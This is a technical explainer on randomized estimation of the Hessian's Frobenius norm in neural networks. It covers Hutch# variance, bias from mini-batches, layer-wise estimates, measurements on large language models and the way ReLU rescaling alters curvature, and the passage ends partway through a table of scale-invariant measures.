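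According to *Global Lanczos with stochastic error correction for trace estimation of matrix functions* (2026), Hutch++ can build an approximation of rank about m/3 from m products with the matrix whose trace is being estimated, while XTrace reaches rank m/2 and its variant XNysTrace reaches rank m. For F² that matrix is H², so each product takes two Hessian-vector products in a straightforward implementation.

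All these methods require the program to hold many vectors of length p in memory at once and make them orthogonal, which takes a lot of memory and computation on a large network. Step 2 also cannot start until step 1 has finished, so the products cannot all run in parallel.

### Hutch#: three averages

Chen, Halikias and colleagues (2026), in *Hutch#*, introduced a method that reaches the same 1/ε rate without orthogonal vectors and without waiting for earlier results. Its name is pronounced "Hutch sharp". It uses two independent groups of Gaussian vectors, ω₁, …, ωᵣ and ψ₁, …, ψᵣ, and the estimate is

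F² ≈ (1/r) Σᵢ |Hωᵢ|² + (1/r) Σⱼ |Hψⱼ|² − (1/r²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (ψⱼ·Hωᵢ)².

For a general matrix A, the method multiplies one group of random vectors by A and the other by its transpose Aᵀ. A Hessian equals its own transpose, so all 2r products are ordinary Hessian-vector products. The last term needs only dot products between vectors the program already has.

The estimate is unbiased because each of its three terms has an average of F². For the two single sums, this is the result behind the simple estimator. For the double sum, let x = Hωᵢ for a fixed ωᵢ. The average of (ψⱼ·x)² over the random choice of ψⱼ is |x|², and the average of |x|² over ωᵢ is F². The estimate therefore averages F² + F² − F² = F².

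The argument also holds for sign vectors. With r = 1 in the two-parameter example, there are four equally likely cases.

| ω | ψ | Squared length of Hω | Squared length of Hψ | (ψ·Hω)² | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 25 | 25 | 49 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 25 | 5 | 1 | 29 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 5 | 25 | 1 | 29 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 5 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Average | | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

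The average is right, but 1 and 29 are both poor estimates of 15. Averaging the two squared lengths would have given 25, 15, 15 or 5. Hutch# does badly with so few vectors and has an advantage only when r is larger.

A matrix with one non-zero eigenvalue λ shows where the advantage comes from. Let x be the average squared component of the ω vectors along the eigenvector, and y the same average for the ψ vectors. Both are close to 1. The three terms are λ²x, λ²y and λ²xy, so the estimate is

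λ²(x + y − xy) = λ²[1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)].

The estimate's error is the product of the errors in x and y. With r = 100, x and y are each off by about 14%, so the estimate is off by only about 2%. Under the same formula, the estimate can be negative, for example when x = y = 3, and then F cannot be calculated from it. This is likely only when r is very small.

### The variance of Hutch#

For a general spectrum, Chen and colleagues prove that

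variance of the Hutch# estimate = (2/r²)(Σ λᵢ⁴ + F⁴).

The proof treats Hutch# as a crude form of Hutch++. Let B be the average of the r matrices (Hψⱼ)(Hψⱼ)ᵀ. B is a rough, low-rank approximation of H², and its trace is the average of the |Hψⱼ|². Rearranging the three terms gives

estimate = trace(B) + (1/r) Σᵢ ωᵢᵀ(H² − B)ωᵢ.

The trace of B is known exactly, and the ω vectors are used to estimate the trace of the remainder. The rest of the proof has three steps.

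1. Fix the ψ vectors. Averaged over the ω vectors, the estimate is trace(B) + trace(H² − B) = F², however bad an approximation B is. The ψ vectors therefore affect the variance only through the size of H² − B.
2. By the variance formula for a trace, the variance over the ω vectors is 2/r times the squared Frobenius norm of H² − B.
3. Now average over the ψ vectors. For x = Hψ, the matrix xxᵀ has mean H², and the average of |x|⁴ is F⁴ + 2Σλᵢ⁴. The average squared distance of xxᵀ from H² is this number minus the squared Frobenius norm of H², which is Σλᵢ⁴. That leaves F⁴ + Σλᵢ⁴. B averages r such matrices, which divides the squared distance by r.

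Multiplying the results of steps 2 and 3 gives the formula. Since Σλᵢ⁴ is at most F⁴, the variance is at most 4F⁴/r², so the relative error is at most 2/r for any matrix.

Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its mean, turns this into a guarantee. It shows that 90 vectors in each group, or 180 products, are enough to estimate F² to within 10% with 95% probability. For the simple estimator, the same guarantee takes 4,000 products when R = 1. Both figures are conservative. For very small failure probabilities, Chen and colleagues suggest running the method several times and taking the median, because the number of runs then grows only with the logarithm of one over the failure probability.

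### Why no method can do better than order 1/ε

Meyer and colleagues proved that any method for estimating a trace needs at least on the order of 1/ε matrix-vector products in the worst case. Their bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor when later vectors may depend on earlier results. *Lessons from Trace Estimation* (Meyer, 2021) gives a short argument that removes this factor, and the same idea works for the Frobenius norm of a symmetric matrix.

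Suppose a symmetric matrix has 100 rows and its entries, apart from the symmetry, are independent normal draws with variance 1 (2 on the diagonal). Rotating the axes does not change the matrix's distribution, so any 50 matrix-vector products reveal no more than its first 50 columns would. By symmetry, those columns also give the first 50 rows, but the remaining 50-by-50 block is still random. The sum of that block's squared entries has a standard deviation of about 100, and F² is about 10,000, so no method using 50 products can reliably get the error in F² much below 1%.

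With d rows instead of 100, d/2 products leave a relative error of about 1/d. Choosing d close to 1/ε shows that the number of products must grow in proportion to 1/ε. The bound applies to large networks too, since the hard matrix could be a block of a much larger Hessian that is zero elsewhere. It is a worst-case bound, so it does not rule out faster methods for Hessians with particular spectra.

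Reaching this rate requires H to be symmetric, so that every product Hv is also a product with Hᵀ. *Transpose-free linear algebra* (Halikias, Hochstenbach and Townsend, 2026) proves that a program needs on the order of 1/ε² products for a general matrix A if it can compute Av but not Aᵀv. The proof uses a large matrix whose only non-zero row is a random vector g. Each product with A gives one number, g·v, and it takes about 1/ε² such numbers to distinguish two slightly different lengths of g. A single product with Aᵀ would give all of g.

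### When Hutch# beats the simple estimate

A fair comparison gives both methods the same total number of products, m. The simple estimator uses m probes, and Hutch# has r = m/2 vectors in each group. Dividing each variance by F⁴ gives the squared relative errors:

simple: 2/(mR), Hutch#: 8(R + 1)/(m²R).

Hutch# has the smaller error when 8(R + 1)/m² is less than 2/m, which means

m > 4(R + 1).

When one eigenvalue dominates, Hutch# is more accurate than the simple estimator with nine or more products (in practice ten, since m must be even). To be more accurate, it needs more than 44 products when R = 10 and more than 4,004 when R = 1,000. For m = 100 and R = 10, the relative errors are about 3.0% for Hutch# and 4.5% for the simple estimator. The choice of estimator therefore matters most for the concentrated spectra that trained networks usually have.

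A program can also avoid choosing. The products for Hutch# already contain a simple estimate, the average of all 2r squared lengths. Chen and colleagues combine the two, giving weight α to Hutch# and 1 − α to the simple estimate. The two errors are uncorrelated: if we fix either group of vectors, Hutch# still averages F², so its error cannot follow the error in that group's squared lengths. The best weights are then inversely proportional to the variances, which gives

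α = m/(m + 4(R + 1)).

At the break-even point α is one half. The table shows the relative errors of F² for m = 100.

| Effective rank R | Simple | Hutch# | Weighted, best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 24 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.3% |

The best α depends on R, which has to be estimated. Squaring the simple estimate of F² gives an estimate of F⁴. For two independent probes ω and ω′, the squared dot product of Hω and Hω′ has expected value Σλᵢ⁴, so a program can estimate this sum by splitting one group of vectors into halves and averaging over all pairs with one vector from each half. This takes no further products with H. The estimate of R can be rough. If F⁴ and Σλᵢ⁴ are each estimated to within a factor of two, the variance is at most 56% above its minimum.

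In their experiments, Chen and colleagues use the same vectors to choose α and to compute the estimate. Their proofs do not cover this, because α then depends on the errors it weights.

*Improved bounds for randomized Schatten norm estimation of numerically low-rank matrices* (Chu and Cortinovis, 2024) studies estimators that extend the idea to sums of any even power of the eigenvalues. (A Schatten norm is a root of such a sum.) The estimator for Σλᵢ^(2q) multiplies dot products of the vectors Hωᵢ around a cycle of q different probes and averages over many cycles. For q = 1 this is the simple estimator, and for q = 2 it gives the sum in the definition of R. Estimating more powers gives more information about the shape of the spectrum and can reuse the same batch of products, but higher powers need more probes. When a few eigenvalues dominate, the number needed for a meaningful estimate grows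 roughly as q².

### Numerical tests

Chen and colleagues tested the simple estimator, Hutch# and the weighted version on four 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, with 200 trials for each setting. The jth largest singular value of each matrix was proportional to 1/jᶜ, with c equal to 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. For a symmetric matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. All four matrices were diagonal, which doesn't affect the results when the probes are Gaussian.

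The error of Hutch# fell in proportion to 1/m, as the theory predicts, and the error of the simple estimator fell in proportion to 1/√m. Hutch# was much more accurate when the singular values fell off quickly, but the simple estimator could be better for c = 0.5. This difference is explained by the effective rank, R. For c = 0.5, R is about 34, so the break-even point is around 140 products. For c = 1, R is about 2.5, so the break-even point is 14. For the steeper spectra, the break-even point is below 10.

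The weighted version had the lowest error for every matrix and every number of products tried. Choosing α from the estimated R gave almost the same accuracy as choosing it from the true spectrum.

A separate set of tests included Hutch++, Nyström++ and Hutch♭ ("Hutch flat"), another method from the same paper. Hutch♭ replaces the crude matrix B with a better low-rank approximation but still chooses all its vectors in advance. It takes 8r products, and its variance is at most 90/r² times F² times the part of F² left after removing the r largest eigenvalues. It did better than Hutch# when the eigenvalues decayed fast enough. Hutch++ and Nyström++, which use earlier results to choose later vectors, typically had the lowest errors.

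None of these matrices was the Hessian of a neural network. The results still apply to the extent that a Hessian's spectrum is similar, because with Gaussian probes and exact products the error depends only on the eigenvalues. The choice of method depends largely on the hardware. Nyström++ is likely to be the most accurate for a given number of products if the program can store and orthogonalise dozens of vectors of length p. The weighted Hutch# is easier to run when many machines compute products at the same time, because no machine has to wait for another's result.

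## What can go wrong when the estimate is run on a real network?

More probe vectors and better estimators reduce only the error from choosing probes at random. They do not help if the products Hv are computed with the wrong matrix. This often happens because a program computes each product on a random batch of data instead of the full dataset, which makes the estimate of F² too high on average.

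### The bias from random batches

Let H_B be the Hessian of the loss on a random batch, and write H_B = H + D, where D is the batch's deviation from the full Hessian H. The batch losses average to the full loss, so the entries of D average to zero. For a given batch, averaging |H_B v|² over probes gives the sum of the squared entries of H_B, and each of these is

(Hᵢⱼ + Dᵢⱼ)² = Hᵢⱼ² + 2HᵢⱼDᵢⱼ + Dᵢⱼ².

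Averaging over batches removes the middle term but not the last one, so

E[|H_B v|²] = F² + Σᵢ Σⱼ E[Dᵢⱼ²].

The excess is the variance of the Hessian's entries from batch to batch, summed over all p² entries. The trace estimate has no such excess, because vᵀH_B v is linear in D. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) draws a new probe for each batch and averages vᵀHv, so its estimate avoids the excess. Averaging the squared lengths of the same Hessian-vector products would include it.

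If a batch contains b independently drawn examples, the excess is S/b, where S is the excess for a single example. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) gives the rule for the products: their typical error shrinks as 1/√b, while the computation grows in proportion to b. Suppose F² is 1,000 and S is a million. With batches of 100, the estimate of F² settles at 11,000, so F appears to be 105 instead of 31.6. With batches of 10,000, F appears to be 33.2. An error bar computed from the probes does not reveal this bias, because the estimates cluster around the wrong value. Hutch# has the same bias, since each of its three averages contains the same excess.

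The largest eigenvalue can be accurate even when F is not. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) treats D as a random matrix and argues that sampling distorts sharp directions less than flat ones. In such a model, a million noise eigenvalues with a root mean square of 0.01 all lie within about 0.02 of zero. This noise can move an eigenvalue of 10 by at most about 0.02, but it adds 100 to F².

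Real batches also distort the large eigenvalues. *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (2020) shows this for VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100: with batches of 128 images, the extreme eigenvalues are much larger and the bulk is wider. In *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* (2024), Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues took a batch of 512 images, found the 100 directions in which its loss curved most, and measured the curvature along them again on other data. The curvature on the first batch was roughly ten times too high, whereas other batches gave values close to those of the full training set. Tatzel and colleagues call this regression to the mean, since a direction chosen for being steep on one batch is usually less steep on the next. The tenfold figure is not the error in F, because the steepest directions of the full Hessian differ from those of the batch.

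The bias may be small for language models measured on plenty of text. Granziol and Juarev increased the data for a 160-million-parameter model by a factor of 30 and saw no meaningful change in the spectrum. But they compared the shapes of spectra, which might not reveal a small amount of noise.

For some purposes, the batch Hessian is the right one to measure. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) find that the stability of stochastic gradient descent depends on the curvature of the batch losses along their own gradients. This curvature is generally larger than the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian.

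### Multiplying the same probe on two batches

Computing Hv for the same probe on two independent batches and taking the dot product of the two results removes the bias. The terms to average are now (Hᵢⱼ + Dᵢⱼ)(Hᵢⱼ + D′ᵢⱼ), where D and D′ are independent with mean zero, so the expected value of each term is Hᵢⱼ².

In the two-parameter example, suppose half of all batches have the Hessian A = [[5, 1], [1, 3]] and the other half have B = [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. Their average is the full Hessian, [[3, 1], [1, 2]], with F² = 15. The table gives the dot product of the two results, averaged over all sign vectors.

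| Hessians of the two batches | Average dot product |
|---|---|
| A and A | 36 |
| A and B | 10 |
| B and A | 10 |
| B and B | 4 |
| Average | 15 |

Squaring a single product would give 36 or 4, with an average of 20. The traces of A and B are 8 and 2, which average to the correct 5.

The remedy need not take more computation, because a program can split each batch in half. *Unfolding without Iterations, Adversaries, or Surrogates* (2026) recommends this for the squared length of a gradient, which has the same bias. With K batches and results h₁, …, h_K for one probe, we can average over all the pairs at once:

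(|h₁ + … + h_K|² − |h₁|² − … − |h_K|²) / (K(K − 1)).

The estimate can be negative when the noise is large. Replacing negative values with zero would bring back some bias, so it is better to average over the probes first. Batches that share no examples are also slightly dependent, but for a data set of N examples this lowers the estimate by only S/(N − 1).

If the data set is small enough, averaging Hv over all of it before squaring, as in the procedure given earlier, avoids the problem. The `hutchinson_squared_fro` function in curvlinops squares whatever product it receives, so the user has to make sure that the matrix is computed on the intended data.

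The choice of batch also adds noise to the trace estimate. In *Stochastic Estimation of the Layer-wise Hessian Trace for Monitoring Neural-network Training*, Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026) split the variance of the estimate into a part that shrinks with the number of probes and a part that depends only on the batch. For two image classifiers and batches of 128, the two parts are equal at 5 to 10 probes. Beyond that point, adding probes on the same batch can at most halve the variance, so new batches are a better use of computation.

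### Settings that change the Hessian

If Hv includes a weight-decay penalty that adds γ to every eigenvalue, F² increases by 2γ × trace + pγ². For the spectrum with ten eigenvalues of 10 and a million of 0.001, γ = 0.0005 raises the trace from 1,100 to 1,600 but F only from 31.64 to 31.66. γ equals the weight-decay coefficient in the penalty that Tatzel and colleagues use, but twice the coefficient in the one that Bolshim and Kugaevskikh use.

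Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step. If it stays on during the measurement, each Hessian-vector product is computed on a different random network, and squaring the products adds the variance between these networks to the estimate. The error can be much larger with finite differences. If the two gradients use different selections and so differ by a vector of length 0.01, dividing by 2ε with ε = 0.001 gives an error of length 5.

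Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values using their mean and spread. In training mode these come from the current batch, so the loss on one image depends on which other images are in the batch. The batch Hessians therefore don't average to a single full-data Hessian, and even the trace can depend on the batch size. In evaluation mode the network uses stored averages instead, which avoids this problem.

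Researchers disagree about whether to run the network in training or evaluation mode. Tatzel and colleagues removed dropout, and Bolshim and Kugaevskikh used evaluation mode for batch normalisation. Granziol and Juarev kept a language model in training mode while fine-tuning it, so that the Hessian-vector products would describe the loss the optimiser encounters. Both choices are reasonable, but they can give different estimates.

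Some measurements cover only part of the network. *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks with Stochastic Estimators of Hessian Trace* (Liu, Yu and Lin, 2023) leaves out the biases, and the study of chemical language models covers only the encoder. Leaving out parameters deletes rows and columns of H, so F can only fall or stay the same, but the trace can rise or fall.

Low-precision arithmetic can make the final sum inaccurate, as well as inflating F² through errors in the products. In bfloat16, a running total of ones stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. Granziol and Juarev found that they could store long vectors in bfloat16 with little effect on the spectrum, as long as they computed the dot products in 32-bit arithmetic.

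If training stopped before reaching a minimum, F still describes the Hessian at that point, but the remaining gradient g also affects how the loss changes after a step. After a random step σv, the mean squared length of the gradient is about |g|² + σ²F², so we can't calculate F from that length alone.

Whether a point looks like a minimum can depend on the data used for the estimate. In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) found negative Hessian eigenvalues for the language model Pythia 12B on a small sample of its training data. They disappeared when he used a larger sample. On text from another source, large negative eigenvalues remained even with more data.

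### One layer at a time

A single F does not show where in the network the curvature lies. To find out, we can divide H into blocks, with H₁₁ for the parameters of layer 1, H₁₂ for the interactions between layers 1 and 2, and so on. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh estimate the trace of every diagonal block from the same products:

1. Draw one sign vector v for the whole network and compute Hv.
2. Cut v and Hv into pieces, one per layer.
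3. For each layer, take the dot product of its piece of v with its piece of Hv.
4. Repeat with new probes and average each layer's results.

Layer 1's part of Hv is H₁₁v₁ + H₁₂v₂ + …. Its dot product with v₁ averages to the trace of H₁₁, because cross terms such as v₁ᵀH₁₂v₂ average to zero when v₁ and v₂ are independent with mean zero. A 50-layer network therefore needs no more products than a one-layer network.

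The interactions still add noise. If each parameter in the two-parameter example is its own layer, the probe (1, 1) gives the estimates 4 and 3, and the probe (1, −1) gives 2 and 1. The averages, 3 and 2, are correct, but each estimate has a variance of 1. The paper's variance formula, which applies to probes confined to one layer, would give zero here. In general, the single-product method adds the squared Frobenius norms of the layer's interaction blocks to the variance for one probe.

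Bolshim and Kugaevskikh also warn against treating a weight that the network uses in several places, as convolutional layers do, as several separate parameters. For example, the loss w² has second derivative 2. If we write it as a × b, where a and b are both copies of w, the second derivative with respect to either copy alone is zero, and all the curvature comes from the mixed derivative with respect to a and b.

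They used the method to detect when image classifiers were memorising wrong labels. It raised an alarm in 179 of 180 runs with corrupted labels and in 16 of 120 clean runs. They estimated the extra computation at no more than 10% for networks of up to about 50 million parameters, with ten probes every hundred training steps. If each Hessian-vector product takes as long as two to four gradients, as in the ICLR Blogposts benchmark, the extra computation would be about 20% to 40%.

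The same shortcut does not give each block's Frobenius norm. The squared length of layer 1's piece of Hv averages to ‖H₁₁‖² + ‖H₁₂‖² + …, which includes the layer's interactions with other layers. In the example, the two layers give 10 and 5, which add up to the full F² of 15. To isolate a layer's own block, we have to set the probe to zero everywhere else, which takes a separate product for each layer. The diagonal blocks then give 9 and 4. Their sum, 13, is less than F² because it leaves out the two off-diagonal entries.

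Adding up squared norms computed one block at a time leaves out the interactions between blocks, which can make up most of F² in a language model. Granziol and Juarev divided Qwen-0.6B into 28 blocks and compared each block's piece of Hv with the product from a probe confined to that block. The difference was on average 94% as long as the full piece. Squaring this suggests that interactions with other blocks contributed almost 90% of a typical piece's squared length, so the blockwise sum would capture only about a tenth of F².

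For a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters, the relative difference was even larger, at 121%. Interactions alone cannot easily explain this, since on average they can contribute at most the whole squared length. Rounding may have contributed, because the differences had a mean length of only 0.004, close to the errors expected in 16-bit arithmetic.

### Measurements on large language models

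Exact Hessian-vector products are practical for small language models. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses them in experiments on 130-million-parameter models and includes the interactions between weight matrices.

One obstacle for much larger models is that fast attention routines such as Flash Attention typically lack the second derivatives needed for an exact product, as Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs*. Granziol turned Flash Attention off and computed exact products for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on eight Nvidia H200 processors. He usually ran ten Lanczos steps, each requiring one product. He allows three hours per product, or 24 processor-hours, so a hundred probes would take twelve and a half days on the same machine.

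Finite differences are faster than the exact method. Granziol and Juarev used them to compute one product for 80 text sequences in 22 seconds on a 32-billion-parameter model. On the same model, the exact method took 90 seconds for 32 sequences, about ten times as long per sequence. Granziol and Juarev ran their largest model on sequences of only 64 tokens (words or parts of words).

Both papers are about spectra, but we can also estimate F from Granziol's published values. Replacing the logarithms in the quadrature formula with squares gives p(w₁μ₁² + … + wₘμₘ²), the estimate of F² from the starting probe. For the 70-billion-parameter model on a quarter of the WikiText data set, this gives F ≈ 160,000. About 96% of F² comes from negative values of μ, so the large F here mostly reflects downward curvature, and we should not read it as the sharpness of a minimum.

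On 1% of a news data set, the same calculation gives F ≈ 19,000, which is too low. One of the representative values in that run is about −72,000. In exact arithmetic these values never lie outside the range of the true eigenvalues, so F must be at least 72,000. The estimate is low because the probe happened to be almost at right angles to the corresponding eigenvector. Granziol used a single probe for each spectrum and did not expect repeats to matter much, because large random vectors tend to average out. That may be true of the spectrum's overall shape, but repeats do matter for F when a few eigenvalues dominate.

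Other groups have replaced Hessian-vector products with faster methods. Kalra and colleagues search for the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would raise the loss. They double or halve the rate until they bracket this value, then narrow the bracket, which usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. They define "critical sharpness" as two divided by this learning rate, and they measured it on models of up to 7 billion parameters. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues. It cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue, which is at most F, so it gives a lower bound on F but not an estimate of it.

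*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) measures sharpness in billion-parameter models by perturbing their weights. On Pythia-14m, which is small enough for a direct check, this measure closely followed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian throughout training. That agreement may not hold in models a hundred times larger.

*The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses only gradients. It estimates the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which approximates the Hessian near a minimum, and averages it over each type of layer. The diagonal is enough to compute a trace, but the squared Frobenius norm F² also includes the off-diagonal entries, which this estimate leaves out.

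*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covers Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, replaces the Hessian's trace with the mean squared length of g, the gradient for a single token. The two are equal if the model's predicted probabilities match the data, because the Hessian is then the average of ggᵀ over tokens. Under the same assumption, F² would be the average of (g·g′)² over pairs of independently drawn tokens. The assumption is questionable when the Hessian still has large negative eigenvalues, since an average of ggᵀ cannot have any negative eigenvalues.

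### What a report should state

*Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) is a good model for reporting a trace. It specifies a fixed set of held-out batches, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, exact products and ten sign vectors. These details also show that its Hessian belongs to the validation loss, which is not the loss that training reduced. For another group to reproduce a Frobenius norm, a report should state:

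- the model and checkpoint, the training loss and the length of the gradient there
- which parameters the Hessian covers, how many there are, and how the program treats shared weights
- the exact loss, including any weight-decay term and whether it is a sum or an average over examples or tokens
- the data set, the number of examples, the sequence length for text, and whether every probe used the same data
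- the batch size, and whether the program averaged the products over batches before squaring, used independent pairs, or squared each batch's product separately
- whether dropout was on, and which statistics batch normalisation used
- whether the products were exact or came from finite differences, with the step size and the length of the probes in the latter case
- the number format for the weights, the products and the final sums
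- the estimator, the type and number of probes, and the random seed
- whether the result is F, F² or F divided by √p, with separate error bars for the choice of probes and the choice of data
- the trace from the same products, and the most negative eigenvalue if it is available

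## Can the Frobenius norm change while the network's behaviour stays the same?

Yes, in many networks we can double the weights of one layer and halve those of the next, which changes the Frobenius norm F but none of the outputs. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore have very different values of F, even if both estimates are exact.

### A network with two parameters

The smallest example is the ab network, which multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so its output is y = abx. Its loss on a single training example with input 1 and correct output 1 is ½(ab − 1)². The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, and at every such point the network computes the same function, y = x.

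The gradient is ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a). Differentiating again gives b² and a² on the diagonal of the Hessian and 2ab − 1 off it. On the curve ab = 1, this is

H = [[b², 1], [1, a²]].

The determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other equals the trace. The trace, the largest eigenvalue and F are therefore all a² + b². At a = b = 1, F is 2. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, F is 100.01.

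The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction (a, −b), which runs along the curve. The loss rises more steeply across the curve when a and b are more unequal. Raising b by 0.01 adds 0.00005 to the loss at a = b = 1, but 0.005 at a = 10, because the network multiplies changes in b by a. F has no upper limit on the curve, but it can't fall below 2, since a² + b² = (a − b)² + 2.

### Rescaling a ReLU network

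Dinh and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in networks with ReLUs. For one hidden layer, the argument runs as follows.

1. For any α > 0, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). If we multiply the weights into the hidden layer by α and divide the weights out of it by α, the two changes cancel, and the output stays the same for every input.
2. The rescaled network therefore performs exactly as well on new data.
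3. Its Hessian is different. The loss is the same at (θ₁, θ₂) and at (αθ₁, θ₂/α), and differentiating this equality twice gives H′ = DHD. Here D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for each first-layer weight and α for each second-layer weight.
4. At a minimum, H has no negative eigenvalues. Unless H is zero, its trace is positive, so some diagonal entry γ is positive. If γ belongs to the first layer, H′ contains the entry γ/α², and F is at least that large. Shrinking α then raises F without limit. If γ belongs to the second layer, increasing α does the same.
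5. So whenever one minimum performs better than another, some rescaled version of the better one has the larger F.

Dinh and colleagues state the result for the largest eigenvalue, but they prove it using the Frobenius norm. They also show that rescaling a deeper network can make many eigenvalues large at once, at least r − n of them, where r is the rank of H and n is the number of weights in the smallest layer.

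If the hidden layer has biases, we multiply them by α too. We can also rescale one hidden unit at a time, so a network with 10,000 hidden units has 10,000 independent rescalings. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) lists swapping hidden units as a further symmetry. Swapping them only reorders the rows and columns of H, so F stays the same.

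Dividing H into blocks by layer shows how far rescaling can move F. The rescaled network has

F² = ‖H₁₁‖²/α⁴ + 2‖H₁₂‖² + α⁴‖H₂₂‖².

The smallest possible value is 2‖H₁₁‖‖H₂₂‖ + 2‖H₁₂‖², which for the ab network gives F = 2 again. Rescaling can therefore raise F without limit but cannot lower it below this minimum. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) describes a similar limit for the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Some equivalent networks have a better ratio than others, but rescaling cannot always improve it.

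The argument shows that F alone does not determine performance and that a large F does not rule out good performance. F may still be informative among solutions that a single training procedure reaches, because that procedure may never produce badly unbalanced weights. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge the experiments in which flatter minima performed better, and conclude that the flatness rule "cannot be applied as is without further context".

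In networks that use weight normalisation, part of the Hessian has no positive lower bound. Weight normalisation replaces a layer's weight vector w by s·v/|v|, where the number s sets its length and v its direction. Doubling v leaves the network's output unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to v by four, so we can make that part of the Hessian as small as we like by scaling v up. Dinh and colleagues point out that any smooth change of coordinates alters the Hessian at a minimum, so the same function can look sharp in one set of parameters and flat in another.

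### The determinant and the volume

If the two layers have n₁ and n₂ weights, rescaling multiplies the determinant of H by α^(2(n₂ − n₁)) and the volume of the low-loss ellipsoid by α^(n₁ − n₂). Both stay the same when the layers are equal in size. But if the first layer has 1,000 more weights than the second, setting α = 2 multiplies the volume by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

That calculation assumes a non-zero determinant, but the symmetry makes the determinant zero. The loss is constant along each family of rescaled networks, so the Hessian at a minimum has a zero eigenvalue for every independent rescaling. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) concludes from this that the Hessian's rank is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units.

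Dinh and colleagues prove, without the quadratic approximation, that the low-loss region around every such minimum has infinite volume. In the ab network, the loss stays within 0.005 of its minimum in the strip where ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1. At a given a, this strip has width 0.2/a. Its area between a = 1 and a = 10 is 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46, and each further tenfold increase in a adds the same amount, so the total area is infinite. Because the volume is infinite for every such minimum, it can't be used to rank them.

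Adding a constant c to every eigenvalue, as in the section on the determinant, makes the volume finite but also makes it depend on scale again. The shifted determinant of the ab network is c(c + F). With c = 0.1, it is 0.21 at a = b = 1 and 10.01 at a = 10.

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) shows how this affects a Bayesian method that chooses c from the training data. Its example adds a ReLU between the two weights of the ab network. For one data point with input 1 and noise variance 1, the paper's formula gives c = 0.41 at a = b = 1 and c = 0.01 at a = 10, b = 0.1, so the method would assign different uncertainties to two networks that compute the same function.

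### Two replies

One reply is that training does not reach unbalanced weights, because it starts from small random weights and tends to keep them small. Wu and colleagues' bound on how steeply the output changes with the input also depends on small weights. Rescaling multiplies the bound's weight term, ‖B‖⁴, by α⁴ and divides its curvature term, G², by α⁴, so rescaling cannot make both terms small at once, and the bound stays valid.

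We can test the reply on the ab network. With very small steps, gradient descent changes a² and b² at the same rate, so k = a² − b² keeps its initial value. Since F² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b², training ends at F = √(4 + k²). Starting from a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, F ends at 2.0002, almost the lowest possible value. Starting from a = 10 and b = 0.2, it ends at about 100. The reply therefore holds when the initial weights are small, but training does not remove a large initial imbalance.

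Weight decay also favours some scalings over others among equivalent ReLU networks, because its penalty is smallest when each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors have the same length. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is why measures that depend on scale can still be useful for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent and weight decay.

But ordinary training does not always remove the problem. *Normalized Flat Minima* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2019) studied image classifiers trained on data with different shares of random labels, using Adam and no weight decay. In larger networks with normalisation layers, the plain trace of the Hessian no longer distinguished the classifiers, even though nobody had deliberately rescaled them.

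Granziol replies that rescaling changes gradients as well, and yet gradient descent finds good solutions. He adds that practitioners keep the parameterisation fixed during training, so it is unclear whether the objection matters in practice. (He rejects Hessian-based sharpness for a different reason, the growth of weights under cross-entropy.)

The premise is correct, but gradient descent does not work equally well in every parameterisation. In the ab network at a = 1.1 and b = 1, the loss is 0.005, and one step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers it to 0.003. At a = 11 and b = 0.1 the network computes the same function, but the same step raises the loss to 0.62. Practitioners can see the loss rise and choose another learning rate or initialisation. A researcher comparing values of F has no similar sign that two networks differ only because their weights have different scales. Granziol's reply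 is therefore a good defence of comparing runs with the same architecture and training recipe, but a weak defence of comparing runs across architectures or recipes.

### Scaling curvature by the size of the parameters

Researchers have proposed several measures that rescaling does not change. They use different parts of the Hessian and remove different symmetries.

| Measure | What it uses | Rescalings that leave it unchanged |
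|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm scaled by parameter size | The whole Hessian | Whole layers and single units |
| Matrix-normalised sharpness | The trace of each layer's block | Whole layers |
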